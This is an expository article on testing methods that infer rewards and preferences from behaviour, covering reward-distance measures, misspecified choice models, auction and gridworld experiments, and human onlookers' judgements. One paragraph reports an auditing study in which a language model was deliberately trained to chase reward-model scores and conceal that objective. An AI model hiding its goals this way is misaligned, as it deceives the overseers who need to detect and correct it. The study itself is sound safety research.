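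They compared Mirage with rewards that standard methods had learned from data generated with the true reward. One method, like that of Christiano and colleagues, learned from comparisons of pairs of clips. Another, adversarial IRL, trains a reward function and an agent together. The returns below are the total true reward that a newly trained agent received. They are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

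| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Return of new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL (state-only) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On random moves or an expert's moves, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons does, yet it produces the worst agent in the table. Random moves rarely reach the remote spot and an expert has no reason to go there, but an agent trained on Mirage does. Mixing random and expert moves exposes the error because the mixture gets round the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues note that regret tests have the same weakness, since no test that treats a reward function as a black box can check the reward for moves it never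 tries.

The adversarial IRL row doesn't show how much the result depended on which agent was tested. The agent that trained alongside the reward function earned −5.4, almost as much as an agent trained on the true reward. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward function earned −27.3. From the first agent alone, the researchers would have concluded that the method had found the right reward. They could see that it hadn't because they knew the true reward and tested the inferred one on an agent that hadn't helped produce it.

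Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance does limit regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K is at least 1, and it grows if the agents visit some moves much more often than those moves occur in the coverage distribution. The guarantee holds even in untested environments, but it is loose. Regardless of the formula, regret cannot exceed twice the largest reward divided by (1 − γ). If typical rewards are about as large as the largest one, then even with K = 1 the formula gives a tighter limit than this only when the distance is below 1/8.

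No distance of this kind can guarantee that a large value means high regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is zero for any reward function. Skalse and colleagues got a guarantee in both directions by tying the distance to one environment. Their STARC distances also ignore changes to the reward that average out over an action's possible outcomes, as in the example of the late and punctual buses, where two commuters behaved the same way. However, a STARC distance computed for today's bus timetable may be wrong for tomorrow's.

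Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance tracks regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance built with the same kind of arithmetic. They also tested a STARC distance on a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate it from samples. The estimates ranked five hand-made reward functions in the expected order, but put the distance between two equivalent ones at about 0.9, when the true distance was 0. So a distance can be good for ranking methods but a poor guide to whether the best one is good enough.

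EPIC also has a practical problem. Its standard form pairs states at random, including states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward on inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves because a move that is impossible today may become possible after the wall is moved.

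### How an error in the choice model reaches the reward

With simulated agents, researchers can make a choice model wrong by a known amount and see how the inferred reward changes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) did this both in theory and in experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They asked whether a small error in the choice model causes only a small error in the inferred reward or can cause a disastrous one.

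Their main theorem is reassuring. Let θ be the number, or list of numbers, that defines the reward function. Then, on average over possible data sets,

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the choice model)

They measure the error in the choice model by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the situations the person gets into. If the conditions hold, halving the error in the choice model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

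The theorem holds under two conditions. First, exactly one reward function must fit the data best, so the theorem does not cover the ambiguous cases described in the previous section. Second, both the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones must be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that as θ moves away from the value that makes an observed choice most likely, the log of that choice's probability falls at an increasing rate. The constant c is the minimum curvature of this log-probability.

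Suppose the office worker is choosing between coffee and tea, and θ, which is how much better she likes coffee, lies between −3 and 3. Under the noisily rational formula, c is about 0.045. If she likes coffee better by 1 but chooses a little less reliably than the method assumes, with β = 0.7 instead of 1, she takes coffee 67% of the time instead of the expected 73%. With plenty of data, the method infers a difference of 0.7, an error of 0.3, which is within the theorem's bound of about 0.65. If θ could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the bound would be about 21, wider than the whole range. The curvature almost vanishes for strong preferences, because someone who prefers coffee by 9 and someone who prefers it by 10 both take coffee practically every time.

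Hong and colleagues also proved a theorem for continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any data set and any choice model, there is a person who follows the model almost exactly and would be likely to produce those data, but whose preferences the method gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers suit someone whose θ is near 0, and high numbers suit someone whose θ is near 1. This person's θ is near 0, but they also have a fixation on a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the fixation barely changes their overall behaviour. If the only choice an observer sees is a 1 caused by the fixation, the observer wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

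Such a person is contrived, because the fixation has to fall exactly on the observed choices, and Hong and colleagues think the case is unlikely in practice. But log-concavity can also fail in cases that aren't contrived. On a small grid, they found that moving up was the best action when the reward parameter was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so seeing the agent move up is evidence for two separate ranges of values.

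### Gridworlds and moon landings

In Hong and colleagues' first experiments, a simulated agent crosses an eight-by-four grid to reach a goal worth 3. On the way it can stop for good at a waypoint worth 1 or fall into lava worth nothing, and on 30% of moves it slips in a direction it didn't choose. The researchers give the method everything except the goal's value, which it has to infer from the agent's behaviour. They make some agents overconfident that they won't slip and others short-sighted.

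We can estimate how short-sightedness affects the inference. Suppose the goal is six steps further away than the waypoint, and ignore slips. With the correct discount factor of 0.98, an agent should go on to the goal if the goal is worth more than 1/0.98⁶, or about 1.13. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 goes on only if the goal is worth more than 1/0.8⁶, or about 3.8. The goal is worth 3, so this agent stops at the waypoint. A method that assumes 0.98 infers that the goal is worth less than 1.13.

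That large error came from a large bias. In the experiments, biases that barely changed the agent's choices also barely changed the inferred reward, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the error in the choice model. Hong and colleagues also proved limits on how far these two biases can distort choices, but the limits are too loose to explain the good results. With five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit for overconfidence is 75,000 times the error in the agent's beliefs about slipping. The evidence that small biases cause only small reward errors therefore comes from the experiments and covers only the cases they tested.

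The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method infers the pad's horizontal position from how the player flies. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had stopped training early. Again, smaller errors in the choice model went with smaller errors in the inferred position.

They also recruited ten human pilots from their own laboratory and the wider AI research group at Berkeley. These pilots tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a method that assumes they are competent infers the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pilots' pooled flights. They then improved the choice model in stages by mixing in more of this imitation, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

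This is the most realistic of the experiments, but the way the model improves is artificial, because each stage moves the choice model directly towards the pilots' recorded behaviour. A psychologist who improves a model of human error has no such target and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to offset it. The method also had to infer only a single number in the gridworlds and the lander game, and there is much less room for error in inferring where a landing pad is than in inferring what someone wants from a career.

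### Is reward inference robust or fragile?

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they argue from mathematics alone that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and for not establishing whether log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring the error as the difference between θs, for the same reason that EPIC and STARC were developed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations.

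The choice of measure probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Suppose the office worker prefers coffee by just 0.01. Under the noisily rational formula, she takes it 50.25% of the time. If a tiny bias lowers that to 49.75%, the method infers that she prefers tea by 0.01. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared error is 0.0004, which is negligible. By EPIC or STARC, the distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred preference is the exact opposite of the true one.

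For coffee and tea, the first measure seems right, because someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing. But choices that look almost random can also come from a person who cares a lot and chooses badly. Someone picking a pension from forty pages of small print may choose almost at random, even though the decision is worth years of income. In that case a small bias that reverses the inference would do great harm, and Skalse and Abate's measure is the better warning.

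The two analyses also use different standards. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the average error for one true reward, while Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires the inferred reward to be close to the true one for every reward function under consideration. A method can fail the stricter standard and still work well for most of the people it is used on.

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a choice model tolerates a mistake only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some equivalent reward function. A wrong β meets this condition if we only need a ranking, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The condition therefore gives experimenters some idea of which simulated biases are worth testing. Simulating a wrong β doesn't test whether a method's ranking is robust, because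 that error can't change the ranking.

One way around the problem is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They gave simulated agents known rewards and various biases, then trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. Learning the planner sometimes inferred the rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network could only approximate planning, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. Hong and colleagues conclude from this work that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

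Overconfidence and short-sightedness are sensible biases to simulate because psychologists have found both in real people. But people have them together, in varying amounts, along with other biases that nobody has described.

### Preferences created by payment

Experimental economists found a way to set the preferences of real people. Vernon Smith explained the reasoning in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976). Suppose an experimenter promises to buy back a worthless token for $10 from one participant and for $6 from another. If both participants want more money rather than less, and care about nothing else in the experiment, the experimenter knows that the token is worth exactly $10 to the first and $6 to the second.

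Smith knew that participants might care about things other than the payment. Trading takes effort, which may outweigh a small payment. Some participants enjoy winning for its own sake, and some care how much the others earn. Payment works best when it is large enough to outweigh these motives. Even then, the only preference the experiment sets is for money, at a given exchange rate. Experimenters can't make someone care about their sister's health or dislike their job by paying them, so these experiments leave out the kinds of preference that are hardest to infer.

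Experiments that set the true preference in advance are well suited to auctions, because economists routinely infer how much bidders value an item from their bids. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (2005), Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu tested this practice on data from laboratory auctions. The experimenters had assigned every bidder's valuation, so Bajari and Hortaçsu could compare the valuations they inferred with the assigned ones.

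In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Bidders who bid their full valuation gain nothing even if they win, so they bid less, by an amount that depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose there are three bidders, whose valuations are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30. If they care only about average winnings and all bid as well as they can, each bids two-thirds of their valuation. If they dislike risk, they bid more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. Under one standard formula for risk aversion, in which the satisfaction from a gain is its square root, each bids four-fifths of their valuation.

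Suppose a bidder with a valuation of $18 bids $14.40. An economist who assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk multiplies the bid by 3/2 and infers a valuation of $21.60, which is 20% too high. An economist who assumes this kind of risk aversion multiplies it by 5/4 and gets $18. They cannot tell from this bid alone which assumption is right.

Bajari and Hortaçsu fitted four models to the laboratory bids. Two assumed that bidders play the best strategy, one with risk aversion and one without. The third assumed that bidders learn from experience, and the fourth was a version of the noisily rational formula for games. The researchers concluded that the model with risk aversion gave reasonable estimates of the assigned valuations.

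This matters outside the laboratory because many researchers had rejected such methods for assuming that real bidders are more rational than they are. The result suggests that a choice model can assume too much rationality and still be useful. It doesn't prove that the bidders disliked risk. A model with risk aversion could estimate their valuations roughly correctly even if they bid high because they enjoyed winning, but it might then fail in an auction where the two motives lead to different bids.

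### Teaching people a game's reward

The same approach can test the rule for learning from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers since, have assumed that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total reward in a clip its *partial return*, and they doubted that people judge clips this way. They proposed that people prefer the clip with better decisions, which they measure by the regret within the clip. When the outcome of each move is certain,

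regret of a clip = (value of the starting position) − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the most reward anyone could collect from there on. A clip has zero regret if every move in it is the best available.

They tested both models with a game in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep costs 50. Each step costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin earns 1, and a roadblock costs 1. Participants recruited online learned these rewards as amounts of money, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

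Suppose a van starts five steps from its destination on ordinary road. In one clip it drives three steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives three steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The starting position is worth 46, since the van can reach the destination with four steps at −1 each and a fifth that earns 50. The first clip ends in a position worth 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. The second ends in a position worth 43, so its regret is 6. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that more than 99% of people will prefer the first clip.

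Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 usable answers from 50 people and scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that people chose. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers very well, partly because participants could answer "same", which neither model can predict better than a coin flip.

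The researchers then used each model to infer the game's rewards from the answers, worked out the best way to drive under the inferred rewards, and scored that driving by the true rewards. With between about 20 and 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, so the other model was good enough to act on here even though it describes people less well. The regret model's driving was still nearly always slightly better.

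However, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without them its driving was worse than random. The model also has a problem with games that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model predicts the same preferences. But if each step earns 1 instead of costing 1, the best plan may be to drive around forever without reaching the destination. The researchers had to add a workaround because the partial-return model can't use people's answers to distinguish between these two rewards.

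To find out whether the regret model did better only because it fits human judges, the researchers simulated judges who followed each model perfectly in 100 random versions of the game. Each model then learned from its own simulated judges. The regret model more often produced near-optimal driving at every data set size, so answers that follow it seem to carry more information about the reward, besides being closer to how people answer.

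The reference answer is less certain than in an auction, because it depends on participants adopting the goal they were taught. Knox and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules and anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The second exclusion is reasonable, since such a person probably wasn't paying attention, but it removes people who visibly had other preferences and so makes the planted reward look more like the participants' real preferences. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good driving, and they might not recognise good performance in a field they know less well.

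### Thirsty mice and trained language models

An experimenter can set a mouse's preference without instructions by making it thirsty. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow applied IRL to recordings of mice exploring a labyrinth. One group had been deprived of water and could drink from a port deep in the maze. The other group had plenty of water in the cage and got none from the port. The method used only the animals' movements and allowed each mouse's goals to change over time.

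For the thirsty mice, the method found a high reward at the water port, as expected. This check is coarser than the one in the auctions, because the experimenters knew roughly where the reward should be but had no number to compare the inferred reward with. It also does not isolate thirst, since the two groups differed both in how much they wanted water and in whether the port supplied any. The experimenters did not set the mice's interest in exploring or in going back to the cage, so the method's findings about those interests cannot be checked against a known answer.

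Language models are unusual test cases because researchers choose their training objectives. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), by Jared Joselowitz and colleagues, applied IRL to models trained to avoid toxic text. The best recovered reward function agreed with human preferences about 85% of the time. Measuring agreement is a weaker test than the distance measures, since a reward function can agree with people on most ordinary pairs of texts and still, like Mirage, be badly wrong about something rare.

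Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues made the test harder in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would score highly, even where those scores were mistaken, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. One team's failure is weak evidence that a better team couldn't have found the objective from the model's replies. But the successful teams had evidence that someone watching an office worker choose her drinks would not have, including a record of how her preferences were formed.

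## Comparing inferred preferences with what people judge them to be

When nobody has set a preference in advance, researchers can check an inference by asking people what the preference is. They have asked both onlookers, who watch what a person does and say what they think the person wants, and the person whose preference it is. Onlookers have to judge from behaviour, as the method does. The person may know things that onlookers can't see, but can also be mistaken about what they want.

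### Onlookers in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether ordinary people infer goals the way an IRL method does. They showed 16 people 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

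The researchers' models assume that an alien is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the shortest path to its goal. In some mazes, the wall in the alien's way had a gap in the middle, and the quickest way to B was through the gap. An alien that walked around this wall was therefore probably not going to B. When the wall had no gap, the same detour was not evidence against B. The participants' ratings reflected this difference.

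In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and said which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien complete one or more journeys and predicted its path from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average answers and those of four models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

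| Model | Goal during the walk | Goal in hindsight | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a crude rule that uses only the latest move, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model. In most of the animations, all four models gave similar answers. They differed mainly when an alien had walked round the wall and its latest move suited A and B equally well. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour, while the crude rule rated the two about equal. As in the example of the 99 days of boring work, the few cases where the models disagree are more informative than the average over all cases.

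No single model was best at all three tasks. Models similar to IRL can reproduce people's judgements, but to infer a stranger's goals, a method would need to know in advance whether the stranger changes their mind or runs errands on the way. Baker and colleagues compared their models with people's ratings rather than with the goals used to draw the paths, so the correlations measure whether people and models agree, and both could be wrong about the goals.

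### Sweets and electric shocks

Mazes test goals, which are a narrow kind of preference. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested likes and dislikes. They gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice that somebody had made. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

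The researchers' model uses the noisily rational formula to update its estimate of how much the person likes X. In their simplified example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimate for X starts at 1.40. If the person takes X and leaves A, the estimate rises to 1.51. If they take X and leave both A and B, it rises to 1.56, because they chose X over more alternatives. If they take a bag containing X and A and leave B, it rises only to 1.45, because they may have wanted A. If X is in every bag, the estimate stays at 1.40.

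The model ranked the sweets choices in almost the same order as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the shocks choices was 0.90. The model's settings were not adjusted to fit the students' answers, so the match is more impressive than it would be for a model tuned to them.

The experiment also tested whether people make a mistake that psychologists had suspected. When judging whether someone has a trait, people sometimes consider only how well an action fits the trait, and not whether someone without it would have done the same. They might, for example, conclude that someone who took the only bag on offer loves what's in it. Jern and colleagues built this mistake into a model, and its rank correlation with the students' judgments was −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks. This suggests that the students mostly avoided the mistake, at least with all the options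 laid out on a card.

Despite the 0.90 for shocks, the students agreed with one another less about shocks than about sweets. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a rule based on a single feature of the choice matched the ranking better than the model did. The researchers chose the feature separately for each student, which gives such rules an unfair advantage. Still, the average of many people's answers can look like careful inference even when many of them use such simple rules.

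Further experiments repeated and extended a 1974 study in which people compared two choices and said which was better evidence of a preference. Under the older theory's two principles, a choice is more revealing if the chosen option has fewer attractions, and also if the person gave up more attractions to get it. The theory made no prediction for cases where these principles conflict, whereas the model made a correct one. People also didn't expect others to pick the best option every time. The journal published a one-page corrigendum to the paper in 2018, which is worth checking before reusing the paper's figures.

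The two papers are good evidence that people interpret each other's behaviour using something like the noisily rational choice model. That's a success for psychology, but it makes onlookers less useful for checking a method that assumes the same model. Colleagues who didn't know about the broken coffee machine would be as wrong about the office worker as the method was. To learn whether onlookers can correct a method, researchers need cases where assuming noisily rational choice makes the method infer the wrong preferences.

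### One walk to lunch, three preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a short walk to create cases where people can judge someone's preferences. A woman sets out for lunch and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. On the way she passes a doughnut shop and goes in to eat, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started.

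| Why she did it | What she prefers | How an assistant could help |
|---|---|---|
| She was tempted on the way | The café | Suggest a route that avoids the doughnuts |
| She didn't know that the nearer branch was open | Doughnuts | Tell her about the nearer branch |
| She likes the second branch better | The second branch's doughnuts | Leave her to it |

Suppose a method assumes that she is rational apart from random slips, knows which places are open and finds the two branches equally good. It can only explain the walk as random error, because she should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut and kept walking if she wanted the café. If the method allows the branches to differ, it gives the explanation in the third row of the table. It can't give either of the first two, because its assumptions rule out temptation and ignorance from the start.

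Evans and colleagues modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which also explained why Alice kept putting off her paper. They also gave each restaurant two values, one on arrival and one a step later, so that eating a doughnut could be enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards.

In this example with invented numbers, a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 one step later, a total of 2, while the café is worth 9 on arrival. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, and walking itself has a value of 0. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps from the start, the second branch is five and the café is seven.

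At the start, the nearer branch is worth 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8 to her and the café is worth 9/8 ≈ 1.1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 8 − 6/2 = 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 9/3 = 3, so she goes in and eats a doughnut worth 2 in total instead of a lunch worth 9.

A woman who foresees this will act differently. She knows that if she walks past the second branch she'll end up inside it, an outcome worth only about 0.5 to her at the start. Suppose a longer route of nine steps avoids the shop. Reaching the café that way is worth 9/10 = 0.9, which beats the nearer branch's 0.8, so she takes the longer route. A method that doesn't account for temptation would treat her detour as another random error.

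With these numbers, temptation explains her walk only if the café is worth between 6.4 and 15. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the doughnut. The researchers' method similarly inferred from the walk that, if she was tempted, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, but not too much more.

### What onlookers made of the walk

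Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the two walks. In their first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the walks. They had already seen the walker go to the café twice, and they knew she was well informed. Of four possible explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

In the second experiment, people had no earlier walks to judge from, and the walker might have been misinformed. The researchers also changed the detour so that it led past a closed noodle shop. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for the first walk and 40 for the second. Ignorance and ordinary preference ranked above temptation. Several people mentioned the noodle shop, and one suggested that the walker had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The method and the participants agreed on the three most likely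 explanations for each walk. The method ranked temptation lower because that explanation requires the café's value to be in that narrow range. People therefore drew different conclusions from the same walk depending on what they knew about the walker.

The third experiment came closest to a direct test of the inferred preference. Fifty people saw three walks. The walker ate doughnuts on two of them and reached the café on the other, by the long route. A method that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, because she chose them more often. The researchers' method gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants said that she does.

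The similar percentages make that result look stronger than it is. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, although the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. With either margin, the participants could have been evenly split, as they would be if they were guessing. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a method's confidence and the other is the share of people who gave an answer. The experiment does suggest that people don't simply count visits, because nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts.

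The woman could also take a walk like this because she is new to the area and still working out where things are. Researchers have only started to develop methods for people who are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone get better at a task over time. They prove that the observer can recover the learner's reward function under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

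The walker is fictional and nobody specified her preferences, so there is no correct answer to check the participants' judgements against. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at judging others' preferences in simple, familiar situations. That assumption is reasonable for a choice of lunch, but they also name finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### When onlookers can be wrong

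In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked onlookers to judge what simulated walkers preferred. As in the previous section, the researchers had set the walkers' preferences themselves, so they could check both the onlookers' answers and the method's against them.

The experiment is about how people group the things around them. A woman wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If she thinks of all buildings as obstacles, she won't try the door and will go to the fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who knows about the door may wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food. The researchers call her simplified picture of the situation a *construal*, and want methods that infer it together with her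 preferences.

Suppose she makes three trips. On one, the bakery is in the open and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume that when she thinks she can reach more than one option, she takes the one she prefers 95% of the time, and that when she sees only one option, she takes it 95% of the time.

| Preference and construal | Chance of the three trips |
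|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

A standard method assumes that she knows about the doors, so it compares only the first two rows. It infers with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. If we instead give all four rows the same initial probability, the chance that she prefers the bakery is about 91%.

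The researchers' simulations gave similar results. They used grids of dark-blue blocks with light-blue gaps called notches. Walkers either used the notches or treated each block as solid, and preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, giving four cases. The standard method did fine in three. In the fourth, the walker preferred pink, ignored the notches and reached pink on only one of three grids. Here the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. The method that also inferred the construal got all four cases right.

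One hundred people then watched the same walks and said which goal each walker preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right, compared with 70% in the hard case. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the method that infers construals and at 0.76 with the standard one. Each correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each case, so the hard case accounts for most of the difference between them.

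The 70% result matters more than the correlations. Most people correctly judged a case that the standard method got completely wrong, which is evidence that onlookers can catch such errors. But the instructions had told them that some walkers don't notice the notches, and that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. Even with that help, 30% got it wrong, and onlookers in everyday life aren't told which fact the other person has missed.

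Asking more onlookers helps only if most of them are right. If 70% of people judge a case correctly, the majority of a panel of nine will be right about 90% of the time. If only 40% do, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and a bigger panel will do worse. The walker herself could have settled the matter by saying that she hadn't noticed the door.

### Showing people their inferred preferences

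Many methods represent someone's tastes as thousands of numbers, which that person can't interpret and so can't correct. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, turn these numbers into sentences that people can edit.

They were also trying to solve a problem with inferring preferences from choices. Any two options differ in countless ways, and a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. In their example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names early in the alphabet. People dismiss the second explanation without thinking about it, but a standard preference model doesn't rule it out.

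The researchers had a language model list reasons someone might choose one option over the other, then group the reasons into a small set of themes. For films, the model found ten themes, including emotional depth, action and humour. The researchers scored every film on each theme, then used the Bradley-Terry rule to estimate a weight for each theme from a person's choices. A high weight on humour means the person tends to pick the funnier film.

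After each choice, the program could show what it would infer about three of the themes, in words that ranged from wanting to skip something to loving it. One group of participants approved or removed each statement. Another group could change the rating. The program then looked for the weights θ that minimise

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the set of weights implied by the person's feedback. The middle term discourages extreme weights, and the last term pulls the answer towards what the person said. With μ = 0, the program ignores the feedback. As μ increases, the feedback counts more relative to the choices.

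The researchers ran one study on moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449, and each participant made 20 choices. One of the three groups in each study gave no feedback, and the researchers used it to compare the ten themes with ten random combinations of the original numbers. In the other two groups, they compared weights based on choices and feedback with weights based on choices alone.

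They registered three hypotheses before collecting the data: the improved version would better predict a choice left out of the data, participants would prefer its summary of their tastes, and participants would rate its predictions as more accurate. They tested the hypothesis about summaries only in the groups that gave feedback.

Compared with the random combinations, the themes raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, and people preferred the resulting predictions. The effect of feedback was more mixed.

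| Feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary | Preference for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, approve or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change the rating | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, approve or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change the rating | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the last two columns, positive numbers mean that people favoured the version that used their feedback. Every result in the table is statistically significant except the −0.7. The accuracy gains are modest. Over 20 choices, a gain of 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction per person, and 2.3 points is about half of one. Feedback helped most when the program had seen few choices.

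In the third row, people liked the summary that used their feedback and preferred its predictions, although the feedback had not made the predictions more accurate. If Wojtowicz and colleagues had measured only whether people liked their summaries, they would have counted this as one of their better results.

There are at least two explanations, and the data can't separate them. People may have liked the summary because they recognised statements they had approved a few minutes earlier. Or the summary may describe their tastes correctly, but 20 quick choices about what to watch right now are too few, or too dependent on mood, to show it. The comparison is also imperfect because participants judged the version that ran live, while the accuracy test used settings the researchers chose afterwards. But they chose those settings to predict well, and the feedback still didn't help.

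### How much to trust what people say about themselves

A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people can accept a false account of their own choices. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained what they liked about a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

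A summary of someone's own preferences can seem authoritative and mostly plausible, and agreeing with it is easier than thinking of a correction. Approval may therefore be weak evidence that the summary is right. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time, and people approve 95% of the correct summaries and 60% of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved summary is right is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or about 86%, only slightly higher than the original 80%. For a rejected summary, the chance falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.08), or about 33%. With these invented figures, a rejection is far more informative than an approval.

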